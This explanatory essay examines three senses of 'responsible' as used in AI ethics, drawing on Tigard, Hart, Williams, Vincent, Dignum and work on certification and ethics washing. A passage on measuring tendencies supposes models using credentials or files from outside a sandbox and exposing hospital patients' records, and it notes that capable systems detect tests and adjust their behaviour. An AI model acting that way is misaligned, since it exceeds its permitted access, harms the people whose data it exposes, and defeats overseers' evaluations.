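# Three senses of responsibility (normative, possessive and descriptive) and why AI ethics requirements must tell them apart

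## What people mean when they call someone responsible

People call someone "responsible" to praise their character, to say they have a duty, or to identify them as the one who must answer for something that happened. Writing about artificial intelligence uses the word in all these ways, often under the single label "responsible AI", which companies, governments and researchers apply to products, engineers, principles and whole programmes of work. In a short commentary in the journal *AI and Ethics* (published online in 2020 and in the 2021 volume), the philosopher Daniel Tigard distinguished three senses of the word, which he called normative, possessive and descriptive. A rule that an AI system or its maker must be "responsible" demands something different in each sense, so nobody can check whether a company has obeyed the rule without first settling which sense is meant.

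Tigard's example is a young adult called Alex. People say "Alex is a responsible young adult" and mean it as a compliment. Then Alex drives drunk. A forgiving parent may still think the compliment true in general, since one careless night does not undo a settled tendency. But Alex keeps driving drunk, and one day kills a pedestrian. Most people would now withdraw the compliment. Some of those who withdraw it will nevertheless say that Alex is responsible for the death, or that Alex, as a driver, had a responsibility. By the end of the story, then, three sentences are true together:

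- Alex is not a responsible young adult.
- Alex, as a driver, had a responsibility to stay sober.
- Alex is responsible for the pedestrian's death.

Nobody hears a contradiction between the sentence about Alex's character and the sentence about the death, even though only one of them calls Alex responsible. This suggests that the word has more than one meaning. Tigard thinks this variety of uses causes much of the confusion over "responsible AI" and "responsible robotics".

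### Three definitions and three tests

In the normative sense, calling someone responsible is an endorsement. It means that they tend to behave in positive, desirable or socially acceptable ways, or that the speaker hopes they will. In the possessive sense, a person or a body such as a government *has* a responsibility, meaning a duty that may be social, political or moral. Tigard calls this sense possessive because a duty is something one has.

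In the descriptive sense, someone is responsible for an action, an intention or an outcome when some relevant capacity makes them worthy of other people's responses in light of it. In Alex's case, the outcome is the death, and a fitting response might be a demand for an explanation, blame or a penalty. The capacity that makes the response fair is Alex's ability to understand what drink does to a driver. Causing the outcome is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They plainly caused the explosion, but whether they deserve any blame is still an open question.

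We can usually tell which sense a speaker has in mind by asking what the opposite of the claim would be, whether the claim is about the future or the past, and what follows if it is true.

| Sense | Sentence about Alex | Its opposite | Direction | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | "Alex is a responsible young adult." | Alex is irresponsible. | Both: a past record serves as a forecast. | People have some reason to rely on Alex. |
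| Possessive | "Alex has a responsibility to drive sober." | Alex has no such duty. | Forward | Alex ought to do something, and will either do it or fail. |
| Descriptive | "Alex is responsible for the death." | The death is not Alex's to answer for. | Backward | Some response to Alex is fitting. |

The quickest of the three tests is to look at the opposite, because "irresponsible" fits only the normative sense. Nobody can be "irresponsible for" a death. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, an irresponsible person still has duties and can still be held responsible for past acts, but does not habitually take those duties seriously. Failing in a duty is not the opposite of having one either, since a driver who drinks must have a duty in order to fail in it.

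Responsibility can be forward-looking (prospective), for what someone should bring about, or backward-looking (retrospective), for what has already happened. When we call someone responsible in the forward-looking sense, we mean that they owe it to another party to see to something. In the backward-looking sense, we mean that it is fitting for another party to hold them responsible for something. The tense of a sentence is not a reliable guide to which sense is meant. "Alex had a responsibility to stay sober" is in the past tense, but it reports a duty that was forward-looking at the time, because the drive had not yet begun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "forward-looking" differently, for accounts that justify praising and blaming people by the good effects of doing so. Someone who holds such an account can blame a person for a past misdeed purely to improve future conduct.

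The two directions are loosely connected. People are most often held responsible afterwards because they neglected a duty, and those who disagree about the duty will disagree about the blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of voluntary euthanasia, which some regard as mercy and others as murder. But people can also be held responsible without having neglected a duty. Someone who hires a car, for example, may have agreed to pay part of the repair costs after an accident that wasn't their fault.

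### Hart's ship's captain

The observation that "responsible" has several meanings is much older than AI ethics. Its best-known demonstration is a story by the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, which Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reprints in full from Hart's 1968 book. A sea captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he got drunk every night, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship with everyone else aboard. He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He behaved quite irresponsibly throughout the voyage, and his career showed that he was not a responsible person. He always maintained that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the loss. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligent conduct, and a civil court found him legally responsible for the loss of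 life and property. Hart concludes that the captain is still alive and is morally responsible for the deaths of many women and children.

The word or a related form occurs nine times in the passage, yet a competent reader of English follows it without difficulty. Tigard's three senses cover many of these uses. The captain's responsibility for safety is possessive, the remarks about his irresponsible behaviour and his career are normative, and his moral responsibility for the deaths is descriptive. The grammar gives little sign of when the sense changes. The same construction, "responsible for", links the captain to both the safety of those aboard and the loss of the ship. But he would have had the duty even if the ship had come home, while the loss could be attributed to him only once it had sunk.

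The captain's defence depends on such a change. He may well be right that the storms were responsible, in the sense that they were among the causes. But calling something a cause does not imply that it was at fault, and a storm cannot explain itself to a court. The judges were asking whether the captain had to answer for what he did, and showing that the storms were among the causes does not answer that question.

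Some of the remaining uses fit Tigard's scheme less neatly. The doctors meant the captain's capacities, which Tigard includes in his definition of the descriptive sense, and the civil court meant liability, the legal obligation to pay. Hart's list has four senses (role, causal, liability and capacity) rather than Tigard's three. It has no heading for praising someone as a responsible person, although the story depends on such praise. The philosopher Nicole Vincent, whose classification the blog Philosophical Disquisitions summarises, later added one.

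Hart came to this classification late. Boxer (2014), in *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'*, counts eight essays by him on responsibility and finds a full-scale treatment of the word's senses only in the eighth, first published in 1967. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg was making his own catalogue at about the same time. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits the pair with showing how confused the existing legal and moral literature was. Writers often misunderstood which sense others intended, and sometimes mixed up senses in their own work, so improbable claims went unnoticed. Gardner adds that many philosophers have continued to do this, so the confusion in AI ethics is one that specialists share.

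Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, suggests that one word covers role, causal, legal and moral responsibility because all four involve attributing or assigning something to someone: "it's your job, your doing, your liability, your fault." This seems to explain the possessive and descriptive senses well. It is less helpful for the normative sense, which Tognazzini does not list, and in which a speaker credits someone with a good character without assigning them any particular task or deed.

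### Two labels that mislead

Two of Tigard's names may mislead readers who know some philosophy. Philosophers ordinarily call a statement normative if it concerns what ought to be or what is good, and descriptive if it reports what is the case. By that standard, the possessive sense is also normative, since we use it to state obligations. The descriptive sense also depends on values, because calling Alex a fitting target of blame requires standards of driving and ideas about when blame is fair.

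Tigard acknowledges this and claims only that the descriptive sense leaves open whether being responsible is good or bad. Someone can be responsible for a rescue or a massacre. In the normative sense, by contrast, being responsible is good and being irresponsible is bad. Conversation often lacks even the descriptive sense's limited neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people mostly talk of holding someone responsible when they have blame in mind.

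The double meaning of "normative" causes trouble in practice. In *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a study for a British research programme, Tollon and Vallor (2025) first use the word as Tigard does, for a tendency to behave acceptably, and cite him. Two pages later, they write of the "normative concept of responsibility" that moral and legal philosophers analyse, which also includes duty and blame. In this report, "normative sense" always means the sense used as praise.

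### How "responsible AI" became a common label

Tollon and Vallor date the label to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms adopted it for research meant to make their products meet social expectations of fairness, transparency, safety and privacy. Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM, PwC and Accenture later wrote sets of principles or values, and governments soon used the phrase in their innovation strategies. By 2019 there were more than 80 public guidelines.

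The habit of calling a technology "responsible" goes back to "responsible research and innovation", an approach to governing new technology that took hold in Europe in the early 2010s. René von Schomberg, one of its main theorists, wrote that responsibility for the consequences of modern innovations has more to do with the properties of the product than with its owners and creators. In that literature, "responsible" came to describe things rather than people, and to mean something like "socially beneficial".

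Tollon and Vallor suggest that several companies may have preferred "responsible" to "ethics", the term many academics already used, because "responsible" sounds good without defining what is good. Ethics invites open-ended questions about justice and how to live. "Responsible" can also suggest a manageable technical job, one for checklists, impact assessments and fairness benchmarks. Tollon and Vallor give no evidence from inside the companies, but their explanation fits what the companies published. *Responsible AI* (2024), a study of the research literature, lists Microsoft's six principles as accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness, most of which are qualities one might praise in a product.

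Research on the subject grew quickly. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, began their literature search at 2018, when they think most technology companies started to engage actively with responsible AI. They found two empirical studies of industry practice from 2019, 21 from 2022 and 49 from 2024. But Tollon and Vallor report that Google DeepMind, Meta, Twitter/X and Microsoft all disbanded or eliminated responsible-AI teams once the race to sell generative AI had begun, although Microsoft kept an Office of Responsible AI.

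The growth of responsible AI did not bring agreement on what the term means. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a literature review, found that writers use "responsible AI" interchangeably with "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI". It defines the term by merits of the system itself, such as being human-centred, explainable, secure and protective of privacy. The literature study that lists Microsoft's principles, also published in 2024, defines responsible AI as a "socio-technical ecosystem" of techniques, developers and practitioners, which is a description of a field of activity rather than a term of praise. Neither definition identifies anyone who has a duty.

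In *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, Poudyal (2026) measured that omission in 366 titles and abstracts about generative AI in higher education. "Responsible AI" or "responsible GenAI" occurs 83 times and "responsible use" 66 times, while "human responsibility" occurs once and "student responsibility" never. Poudyal concludes that phrases like "responsible AI" rarely tell a reader who must answer for what. Abstracts are short, and the full articles may be more specific. But Poudyal's search terms included "responsibility" and "accountability", so one would expect these papers to name somebody.

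### What Tigard set out to do

Tigard made the same kind of complaint, writing that in discussions of new technology the idea of responsibility often lacks substance and stands in for moral goodness or ethical approval. He wanted developers, policymakers, social scientists and ethicists to reach a common understanding of the concept, and used analytic ethics to help them. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) later included a similar critique of "responsible AI", on the ground that responsibility takes more than behaving in a certain way.

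He says at the start and end of the commentary that he isn't accusing anyone of misusing the word, and at the end he adds that he finds it reassuring that people in different disciplines are working with such a complex idea. All three uses are good English, and telling Alex's story requires all of them. His evidence comes from everyday speech and the scholarly literature, not from a survey of how people in the AI industry talk. However, interviewees in *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021), a study from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, touched on all three senses.

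He argues that the descriptive sense tells us the most, because to use it we have to say what someone is responsible for, in what way and why. He suggests that the normative sense carries the highest risk of harm of the three when people apply it to AI and robotics.

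## Responsible as a term of praise: the normative sense

When people call a colleague responsible, they have usually seen her turn up on time, finish what she starts and admit her mistakes. They infer a general tendency from that record and are telling others that they can rely on her. The praise therefore covers far more than they have observed. They may never have seen her deal with a fire or a bribe, but calling her responsible implies that she would deal well with both.

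People also praise institutions as responsible, and may have done so before they praised individuals this way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, the word became established in European languages only towards the end of the eighteenth century, in debates about representative government, and one of its original uses was to call for "responsible government". The demand that companies be "socially responsible" is more recent.

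The generalisation has less evidence behind it when a product is new, because a robot that has just gone on sale has no record outside its maker's own tests. Tigard's definition still applies, since it covers the hope of acceptable behaviour as well as the tendency. But a buyer who sees "responsible" on a box cannot tell whether the seller means that the robot has behaved acceptably so far or only hopes that it will.

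### Williams's account of the virtue

Philosophers have written far more about blame than about this kind of praise, which Garrath Williams set out to explain in *Responsibility as a Virtue* (2008). He treats responsibility as a virtue, a morally valuable character trait that both individuals and organisations can show. Nicole Vincent's 2009 reply, *Responsibility*, lists thirteen traits that Williams associates with it. Responsible people are reliable and see their projects through. They show initiative, use their own judgment, answer for what they have done and make up for it. They can also tell whether others are doing their part, and they step in or alert someone if not.

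Williams sums this up as a "readiness to respond to a plurality of normative demands", where "normative" has its wider philosophical meaning. The plurality matters because the demands of a job, a family, the law and ordinary decency can conflict. For example, a nurse's shift has ended and her child is waiting at school, but her replacement has not arrived. The rota allows her to leave, but a responsible nurse will see that the rota is not the only thing she must consider, and will find some way to look after both the patients and the child.

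This also explains why people now demand responsibility in every area of life. Modern liberal societies rely on institutions, which give each person particular tasks. Williams argues that institutions also need people who will sustain them and correct their failures. An engineer who reports that another team has skipped a safety check shows this virtue even though the check was not her job.

Williams argues that a responsible person must be able to judge what these demands require. In his encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, he says that we don't tend to call a dutiful child responsible, because the child obeys rather than working out what ought to be done.

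### Jane and John

Vincent disagrees, and gives the example of two children. Jane is eight. She gets herself up, makes her own lunch, does her homework, helps with dinner and looks out for her older brother. She still lacks the mental capacities of an adult, so her parent does not really blame her when she slips up. John is seventeen. He skips school, gets into trouble when he does go, leaves a mess around the house and cannot be trusted to look after his sister. His behaviour makes his family so angry because they have seen what he can do when he tries.

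Jane, then, is a responsible little girl although she is not yet a fully responsible person, while John is a fully responsible person but an irresponsible young man. So the praise doesn't require full capacity, and having full capacity isn't enough to earn it. Vincent also considers the view that the two always go together, which has an absurd consequence. John's irresponsibility would mean that he lacked capacity, and since a lack of capacity can excuse people, he could offer his own irresponsibility as an excuse. In fact, his irresponsibility makes us think worse of him.

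If John had instead been a model citizen until now, his family might forgive a single lapse, but he would still be to blame for it. The parent in Tigard's story about Alex likewise forgives the first drunken drive. On Vincent's account, a person earns the praise by being sincerely willing to act rightly and having a record that shows it.

She grants that we have good reasons to prefer people who also have the capacity. For instance, they are more likely to judge their own abilities accurately, and we have a legitimate claim against them if they mistreat us. She would call people with both qualities "paragons of responsibility". But a quality can be an admirable addition to a virtue without being required for it.

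Jane is an imperfect counterexample, because looking out for a brother more than twice her age takes initiative and some judgment, and both are on Williams's list. He also writes in his encyclopedia entry that the capacities for moral agency are probably a matter of degree. He could therefore reply that Jane has enough judgment for the demands an eight-year-old faces, and that this separates her from a merely obedient child. Even so, he would have to accept that she can earn the praise well before she is open to full blame, which is enough to justify keeping the two apart.

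### A system that behaves well

Vincent was writing about people, but her conclusion is also relevant to an AI system that behaves well and may lack the capacity to be blamed. If she is right, lacking that capacity does not by itself rule out calling the system responsible. An assistant can build up a much longer history than Jane's over millions of conversations.

Her other condition is harder to meet. We take a child's record as evidence of willingness because we know a lot about why children do their chores. A model's good record might come from training that rewarded the appearance of good conduct, and its developers cannot simply look up its motives. Someone could drop the condition and judge by behaviour alone, as Tigard's definition permits, but then "responsible" would mean little more than "reliable", a word we also apply to mechanical parts such as brakes.

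On either reading, the praise does not identify anyone to blame. If Jane forgets to lock the front door and a burglar walks in, her parents will have to deal with the consequences, and they may have to explain why they trusted an eight-year-old to lock it. An AI system praised as responsible in this sense also needs someone to deal with the consequences when it fails and, if necessary, explain why it was given the task.

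The need grows as the system's reputation improves. *Responsibility* points out that we entrust more demanding roles to people who have proved responsible, which gives them more to answer for. If a system cannot be blamed, good behaviour will bring it more work but nothing more to answer for, so either people must answer for the extra work or no one will.

John's counterpart here is a company that is able to test its products but habitually doesn't. We can call that company irresponsible and still hold it responsible for the damage its products cause.

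### Why Tigard thinks the praise does harm

Tigard suggests, "perhaps rather provocatively", that the normative sense is the most pernicious of his three when people apply it to AI and robots. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Calling a system responsible in this sense credits it with a tendency to behave acceptably, which we infer from past observations.
2. Tendencies allow exceptions. A murderer may have been reliable and even trustworthy before the murder, and machines also depart from their usual behaviour.
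3. If responsibility is only such a tendency, then all we can do after a harm is to think of the system as less responsible.
4. A lower opinion of the system does not remedy the harm or its further effects.
5. The word appeals to the public all the same, so companies can profit from it without changing what they do.

The third step depends on the word "only". People who praise Alex keep the right to demand an explanation from Alex later, and a company that advertises responsible AI can still be sued. The danger is that customers or regulators will accept the praise in place of responsibility in the other two senses. The fourth step also goes a little too far. Parents who no longer consider Alex responsible can take away the car keys, and a hospital that loses confidence in a diagnostic system can switch it off. These measures protect future pedestrians and patients but do not help those already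 harmed.

Tigard also does not compare the harm done by praise with what the other senses might do. He calls it trivial to say that developers, policymakers and users have different duties, but such a statement could also reassure the public without changing anything. His argument gives good reason to think praise is a poor substitute for duties and answers, but it does not show that praise is the worst of the three senses.

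The evidence on whether labels raise users' trust in AI is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labelling, cites one experiment in which trust labels did so and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of an increase. Wischnewski's team suggest that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and make less difference to very good or very bad ones. Investors seem to believe that good practice has commercial value. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are more likely to succeed financially, though only 27% thought they had in-house expertise on the subject.

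That gap between belief and expertise creates a problem that Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones pay less for all of them. If every company calls its AI responsible and nobody can check, people will stop believing the claim. Even companies that paid for safety teams and testing then lose out, because they can't charge more for the result.

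### Ethics washing

Tigard calls the commercial abuse of such praise "ethics washing". He means promoting words like "responsibility" to secure softer self-regulation, so that social values become a means to a larger market share. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) use the term slightly differently, to describe a company proclaiming ethical principles to improve its reputation but not acting on them.

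The choice between these definitions affects which remedy might work. Suppose a company publishes five modest principles, keeps every one of them, and uses this record to persuade a government that no law is necessary. The company is innocent on Cihon and colleagues' definition, but may well be guilty on Tigard's. An inspector who compares the company's words with its conduct will catch hypocrisy, but won't notice that the principles were too weak.

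### The Foundation for Responsible Robotics and its quality mark

Tigard's practical example is a quality mark from the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, a Dutch non-profit headed by the technology ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe, who compared the mark to Fair Trade certification. To earn the mark, companies would submit to an assessment against seven values: security, safety, privacy, fairness, sustainability, accountability and transparency.

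The Foundation announced the scheme with the professional services firm Deloitte. According to Verdict, a technology news site, products would receive a rating out of three, shown on a small sticker on the robot and on related websites. A small and diverse group of companies would try it first, and the Foundation's co-director Noel Sharkey hoped to have it working within a year.

Tigard called the Foundation's efforts noble, but he worried that Google, Microsoft and other large companies already promoted many of the same values, and that such promotion by profit-seeking companies might amount to little more than advertising. In a petition for the mark, *Don't let AI and robot companies take away your rights*, the Foundation's supporters openly appealed to companies' commercial interests, saying that joining would help to establish "the public trust needed for commercial success". They also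 insisted that such trust could come only through scrutiny by people without vested interests.

The plan made that last condition somewhat harder to meet. According to RoboValley's report of the announcement, the Foundation and Deloitte would assess companies' products and also help those companies to innovate responsibly. An organisation that coaches applicants has some interest in seeing them pass. The rating would also have hidden a good deal of information. Although accountability was one of the seven values, the owner of a faulty robot could not have learned whom to contact from a rating of two stars out of three.

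The mark does not seem to have got far. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as in its pilot phase and lists no use cases. The entry is undated and may no longer be accurate, but someone would probably have updated it if the scheme had flourished.

### What a certificate can add

A defender of quality marks can reply that the problem is unchecked praise. The issuer of a mark can publish its criteria, let an outsider test whether a product meets them, and withdraw the mark if the product stops meeting them.

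Buyers need this help because they cannot compile the record themselves. Cihon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of quality that are hard to see from outside. Some qualities, such as bias, show up only over many observations, so one rejected job applicant cannot detect them but an organised body could. Others, such as whether the developer tested the system thoroughly before release, cannot be seen without inside information. A certifier with access to the company can supply evidence of both kinds.

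The certificate must then be accurate, meaning that all systems that meet the criteria receive it and no others do. Cihon and colleagues therefore recommend repeated assessment by qualified outsiders who gather their own evidence rather than relying only on the applicant's documents. Failing should also have consequences for the company. They cite some evidence from other fields that certificates can work. Studies of ISO 14001, a certificate for environmental management, found that it correlated with real management practices, and that those practices correlated with better environmental performance.

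Even an accurate certificate can reward the wrong practices. For example, a rule requiring developers to use one demographically diverse dataset could hold systems back once better datasets appear. Cihon and colleagues call it "means-ends decoupling" when companies meet the criteria without advancing the purpose behind them.

Early AI certification schemes were slow to be adopted. When Cihon and colleagues reviewed seven programmes and proposals in 2021, nobody had yet applied to the one Malta had launched the previous summer, and Australia had not enacted its chief scientist's proposal for a "Turing Certification". Finland's online course *Elements of AI* had more than 500,000 sign-ups, but it certifies that a person has learned some basics, not that they have acted well.

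Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten current instruments in July 2026, rating each as strong, partial or none on several dimensions. The ratings below cover five of the ten.

| Instrument | What it is | Assurance | Coverage of the system's life cycle | Signal to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Trust Label | A consumer label from the Swiss Digital Initiative | Strong | Partial | Strong |
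| IEEE CertifAIEd | A certification scheme from an engineers' association | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A standard for how organisations manage AI | Strong | Strong | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding law | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Corporate responsible-AI toolchains | Tools that companies use on their own systems | None | Partial | None |

The Digital Trust Label is the closest relative of the Foundation's sticker and the only one of the ten instruments with a strong market signal. Only the law and the management standard have strong coverage of a system's whole life, and they do much less to help a shopper choose. Papakonstantinou and colleagues based these ratings on judgment rather than measurement, and they have a motive for finding gaps in the existing instruments because they want a new kind of certificate that would also require proof of benefit.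 But they are surely right that a company can satisfy a management standard and still sell a product that benefits nobody.

They would also reserve "responsible AI" for a company's internal processes and use "trustworthy AI" for systems whose good results outsiders have verified. "Trustworthy" would then replace "responsible" as the term of praise and would need the same protection from advertisers.

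Withdrawing a certificate is a formal way of lowering one's opinion, and it gives Tigard's third step more force than he allows. A company that stands to lose sales has a reason to fix its product, but a person the product has already injured gains nothing from the withdrawal. The Maltese scheme partly addressed this problem. Cihon and colleagues report that applicants had to name a responsible administrator and, in most cases, install a component that logged the system's activity and kept the record in Malta. An investigator would then have had a log to consult and a person who could answer questions. A seal of approval could be awarded without either requirement.

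### Praising the people who build it

Another reply is to accept much of Tigard's criticism and praise the machine's makers as responsible, rather than the machine. *Understanding responsibility in Responsible AI* (Constantinescu, Voinea and colleagues, 2021) draws on Aristotle, for whom a virtuous person does the right thing, in the right circumstances and for the right reasons. This takes practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to see what a particular situation calls for when general rules don't settle it. People need practice, not just study, to acquire it.

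They argue that AI systems may match some intellectual virtues that require only study, but that practical wisdom is a challenge for them because it also takes practice. Aristotle thought that virtues of character grow out of natural appetites and desires, which AI systems do not have. The virtue therefore belongs to the designers and developers. Developers now train many models through long trial and error on realistic tasks, so the claim about practice looks weaker than it did in 2021, but the claim about desires does not depend on how much practice a system gets.

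This account conflicts with Vincent's over who can act responsibly. Constantinescu and colleagues hold that an agent can act responsibly only if it could be held responsible afterwards, and like Aristotle, they think children lack the kind of rational choice that virtue requires. By that standard Jane isn't responsible, however well she behaves, and neither is any AI system that cannot be blamed. Vincent's view fits ordinary speech better, since parents call eight-year-olds responsible. The Aristotelian view has a practical advantage for AI, because it prevents a company from advertising a product as virtuous when it can't be held responsible for anything.

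Constantinescu and colleagues recommend ethical training and continuing advice for the people who develop AI, partly because, they note, codes of ethics seem to make no difference to engineers' behaviour. It would be difficult to turn this into another certificate. Cihon and colleagues rate the certification of individuals low on both accuracy and achieving its purpose, and they observe that moral character is hard to test. A two-day executive course, like one they reviewed from Queen's University in Canada, can teach people what the regulations require, but it can hardly show that they will speak up when a product is unsafe.

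Organisations are easier to examine, since auditors know how to inspect their records and procedures. Williams's account also applies to them directly. A company could show the virtue by giving its safety staff real authority, dealing openly with failures and acting on hazards that no regulation mentions. But Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that managers can scale back internal governance without outsiders noticing much, so a company may still be praised for its character after the people who earned that praise have left.

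### Measuring a tendency

Tigard wrote when "responsible AI" mostly meant published values. Developers now measure how often their models misbehave, which gives claims about tendencies a firmer basis. Papakonstantinou and colleagues list refusal rates and adversarial test results among the usual measures. Suppose a developer tests an older and a newer model on the same scenarios in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. The older model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 40% of the scenarios, and the newer one in 3%.

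Figures like these would be much more useful than an adjective, and would give anyone choosing between the two models a reason to prefer the newer one. They also somewhat weaken the second step in Tigard's argument. Tendencies still allow exceptions, but a developer can now estimate how common some of them are.

However, the figures would apply only to those scenarios, and inferring how a model behaves in ordinary use from how it behaves in a test requires the same leap as inferring a colleague's character from her record. The most capable systems are also getting better at detecting tests and adjusting their behaviour, so a low rate may understate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that behaviour depends on who uses a system, for what purpose and under what supervision, and that tests of a model on its own don't capture these factors. They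 report that METR, an independent evaluator, no longer considers testing before release sufficient for accountability.

Even a perfectly accurate rate doesn't show who must answer for a particular incident. Suppose a hospital installs the newer model, and the model uses credentials that nobody meant it to have and exposes patients' records. The patients will want to know who should explain this to them, whether the developer that released the model, the contractor that connected it to the hospital's network or the manager who approved its use. The rate is the same whichever of them is at fault, and the patients would need an answer just as much if such incidents were very rare.

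The figure can still serve as evidence. A developer that knew of a 40% rate and kept it from the hospital would have more to explain than one that had disclosed a rate of 3%. But we can use the figure this way only if we already know what the developer owed the hospital.

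## Having a responsibility: the possessive sense

The question of what the developer owed the hospital is about duties, and so about responsibility in the possessive sense. People don't deserve credit just for having a duty. Hart's sea captain, for example, had a responsibility for his passengers even on the nights he was drunk. A company that announces it "has a responsibility" to protect its users admits that it owes them something, but we can't infer from this that it will fulfil its duty.

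### What someone owes, and to whom

The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel expresses this kind of responsibility as "A owes it to B to see to it that X." Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The developer (A) may owe it to the applicants (B) to see to it that the software does not mark people down for their age (X).

A can be a person or an organisation. If A is a company, someone inside it still has to do the work, and the company's duty does not determine who that is.

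*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) builds its framework on the shorter statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", which leaves B implicit. But A may owe different things to different people, and usually only the person to whom A owes something can release A from that obligation. The supermarket can forgive the developer for delivering late, but it cannot excuse unfairness to the applicants on their behalf. The sales contract will not help the applicants much either, since contractual duties, as Porter and colleagues note, rarely extend beyond the parties to the contract.

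X can be a task, an action, an outcome or a whole area of authority. A duty to run a particular bias test every month leaves the developer little choice, while a duty to keep the ranking free of age bias lets the developer decide how. Van de Poel and Sand (*Responsibility beyond Control*, 2023) would call only the open-ended kind a responsibility and keep the word "duty" for specific actions. Tigard's possessive sense covers both. Inspectors find the specific kind easier to check, but a developer can run the test every month and still sell biased software.

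Van de Poel and Sand take the meaning of "see to it" from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who thought that A must at least make sure that some process is at work that will bring X about, check from time to time that it is still working, and change or replace it if it no longer seems likely to succeed. Their example is the director of a public transport company, who has a responsibility for passengers' safety. We expect her to see to it that the company hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and maintains them, but not to prevent every accident, because a storm or a terrorist attack may cause one despite all her precautions.

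So the director can fulfil her responsibility even if passengers die. She can also fail in it without anyone getting hurt, for instance if she never asks whether her drivers have licences and is lucky. A developer that releases an untested model fails in the same way, even if the model does no damage. An inspector who only counts accidents will therefore miss some failures.

Van de Poel and Sand require only that someone be able to secure X "under normal circumstances", so much depends on what counts as normal. Anyone who offers a chatbot to millions of people can expect some of them to try to misuse it. The developer should therefore prepare for deliberate misuse as the transport director prepares for worn brakes, rather than treat it as an exceptional event like a storm.

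### Tasks, moral duties and legal duties

Porter and colleagues divide the responsibilities that come with a role into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. A task is a job or function that someone has assigned to the role. Moral duties include not harming others without justification and, in some circumstances, coming to their aid. Some legal duties require only the care that a reasonable person would take in the same job, while others are absolute and apply regardless of cost.

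A task, a moral duty and a legal duty can all concern the same piece of work. An engineer at the software company may have the task of testing the ranking for age bias. She also has a moral duty not to help sell a product that she knows will wrong people, and the company may have a legal duty to test it. Her manager can cancel the task, but this doesn't change her moral duty or any legal duty the company has.

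An AI system can have tasks. Most work with computers now involves what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes as tasks distributed among human and technological components. The ranking software has the task of sorting CVs, much as a thermostat has the task of keeping a room at 20 degrees. If the room goes cold, we say the thermostat is broken rather than accuse it of neglecting the people inside. Most writers on the subject think the same holds for AI systems, however difficult the task.

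Porter and colleagues give a legal and a moral reason why AI systems cannot have duties. No legal system, they say, recognises AI systems as legal persons, so AI systems cannot have legal duties, whereas companies are legal persons and can. On moral duties, different philosophers have pointed out that AI systems lack sentience, consciousness, understanding or the capacity to act for reasons of their own. Porter and colleagues instead argue that AI systems are not voluntary actors because they "cannot choose not to act as they do". Someone might object that a chatbot seems to make this kind of choice when it refuses a dangerous request. Porter and colleagues could answer that its training produces the refusal just as it would have produced compliance, but people's choices also have causes, so this answer needs more support than they give it.

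A minority would assign AI systems moral responsibility as well as tasks. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes treating moral responsibility as a role within a system of people and machines, which artificial agents can share, rather than as a trait of individuals. On that view, having a task and having a duty are much less distinct. In the preprint of their paper, Porter and colleagues warn that people and institutions could use the idea of transferring duties to AI to avoid their own.

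### Delegating work that you cannot check

If an AI system can take over a task but not a duty, the duty must stay with somebody. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum thinks it stays with the person who delegated the task. Tigard quotes her claim that this person is still responsible for the result, whether the task went to a human or an artificial agent. The claim comes from her 2019 textbook *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, which shares its title with the 2024 literature review. Dignum argues there that an AI system cannot be a responsible actor because it is an artefact built for a purpose. Even when nobody could have anticipated the system's behaviour, she wants a "chain of responsibility" that leads back to people.

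The claim is plausible when the person delegating can review the work, as an editor can with an assistant's fact-checking, but it is harder to apply when she cannot. Suppose a doctor writes instructions in English for taking a blood thinner and has an AI system translate them for a patient who reads only Georgian. Nobody at the practice reads Georgian. The translation turns "one tablet every two days" into "two tablets every day", and the patient ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

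Dignum seems to be right that the doctor owed the patient instructions he could safely follow, and that using translation software did not change this. But could she see to it that the translation was correct? Van de Poel and Sand suggest that others can fairly assign someone a responsibility of this kind only if that person meets two conditions. The person must know of at least one feasible process that leads to the result, and must be able to monitor that process and intervene in it so that it succeeds under normal circumstances. The doctor cannot monitor the translation by reading the Georgian text.

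But she has other ways to check. She could call an interpreter, have a second system translate the text back into English, or ask the patient to set out the tablets he will take over the next two days. Any of these would probably have revealed a fourfold overdose. So she still has the duty even though she doesn't know Georgian, and she must either find a check that doesn't require reading it or use a translator whose work she has better grounds to trust.

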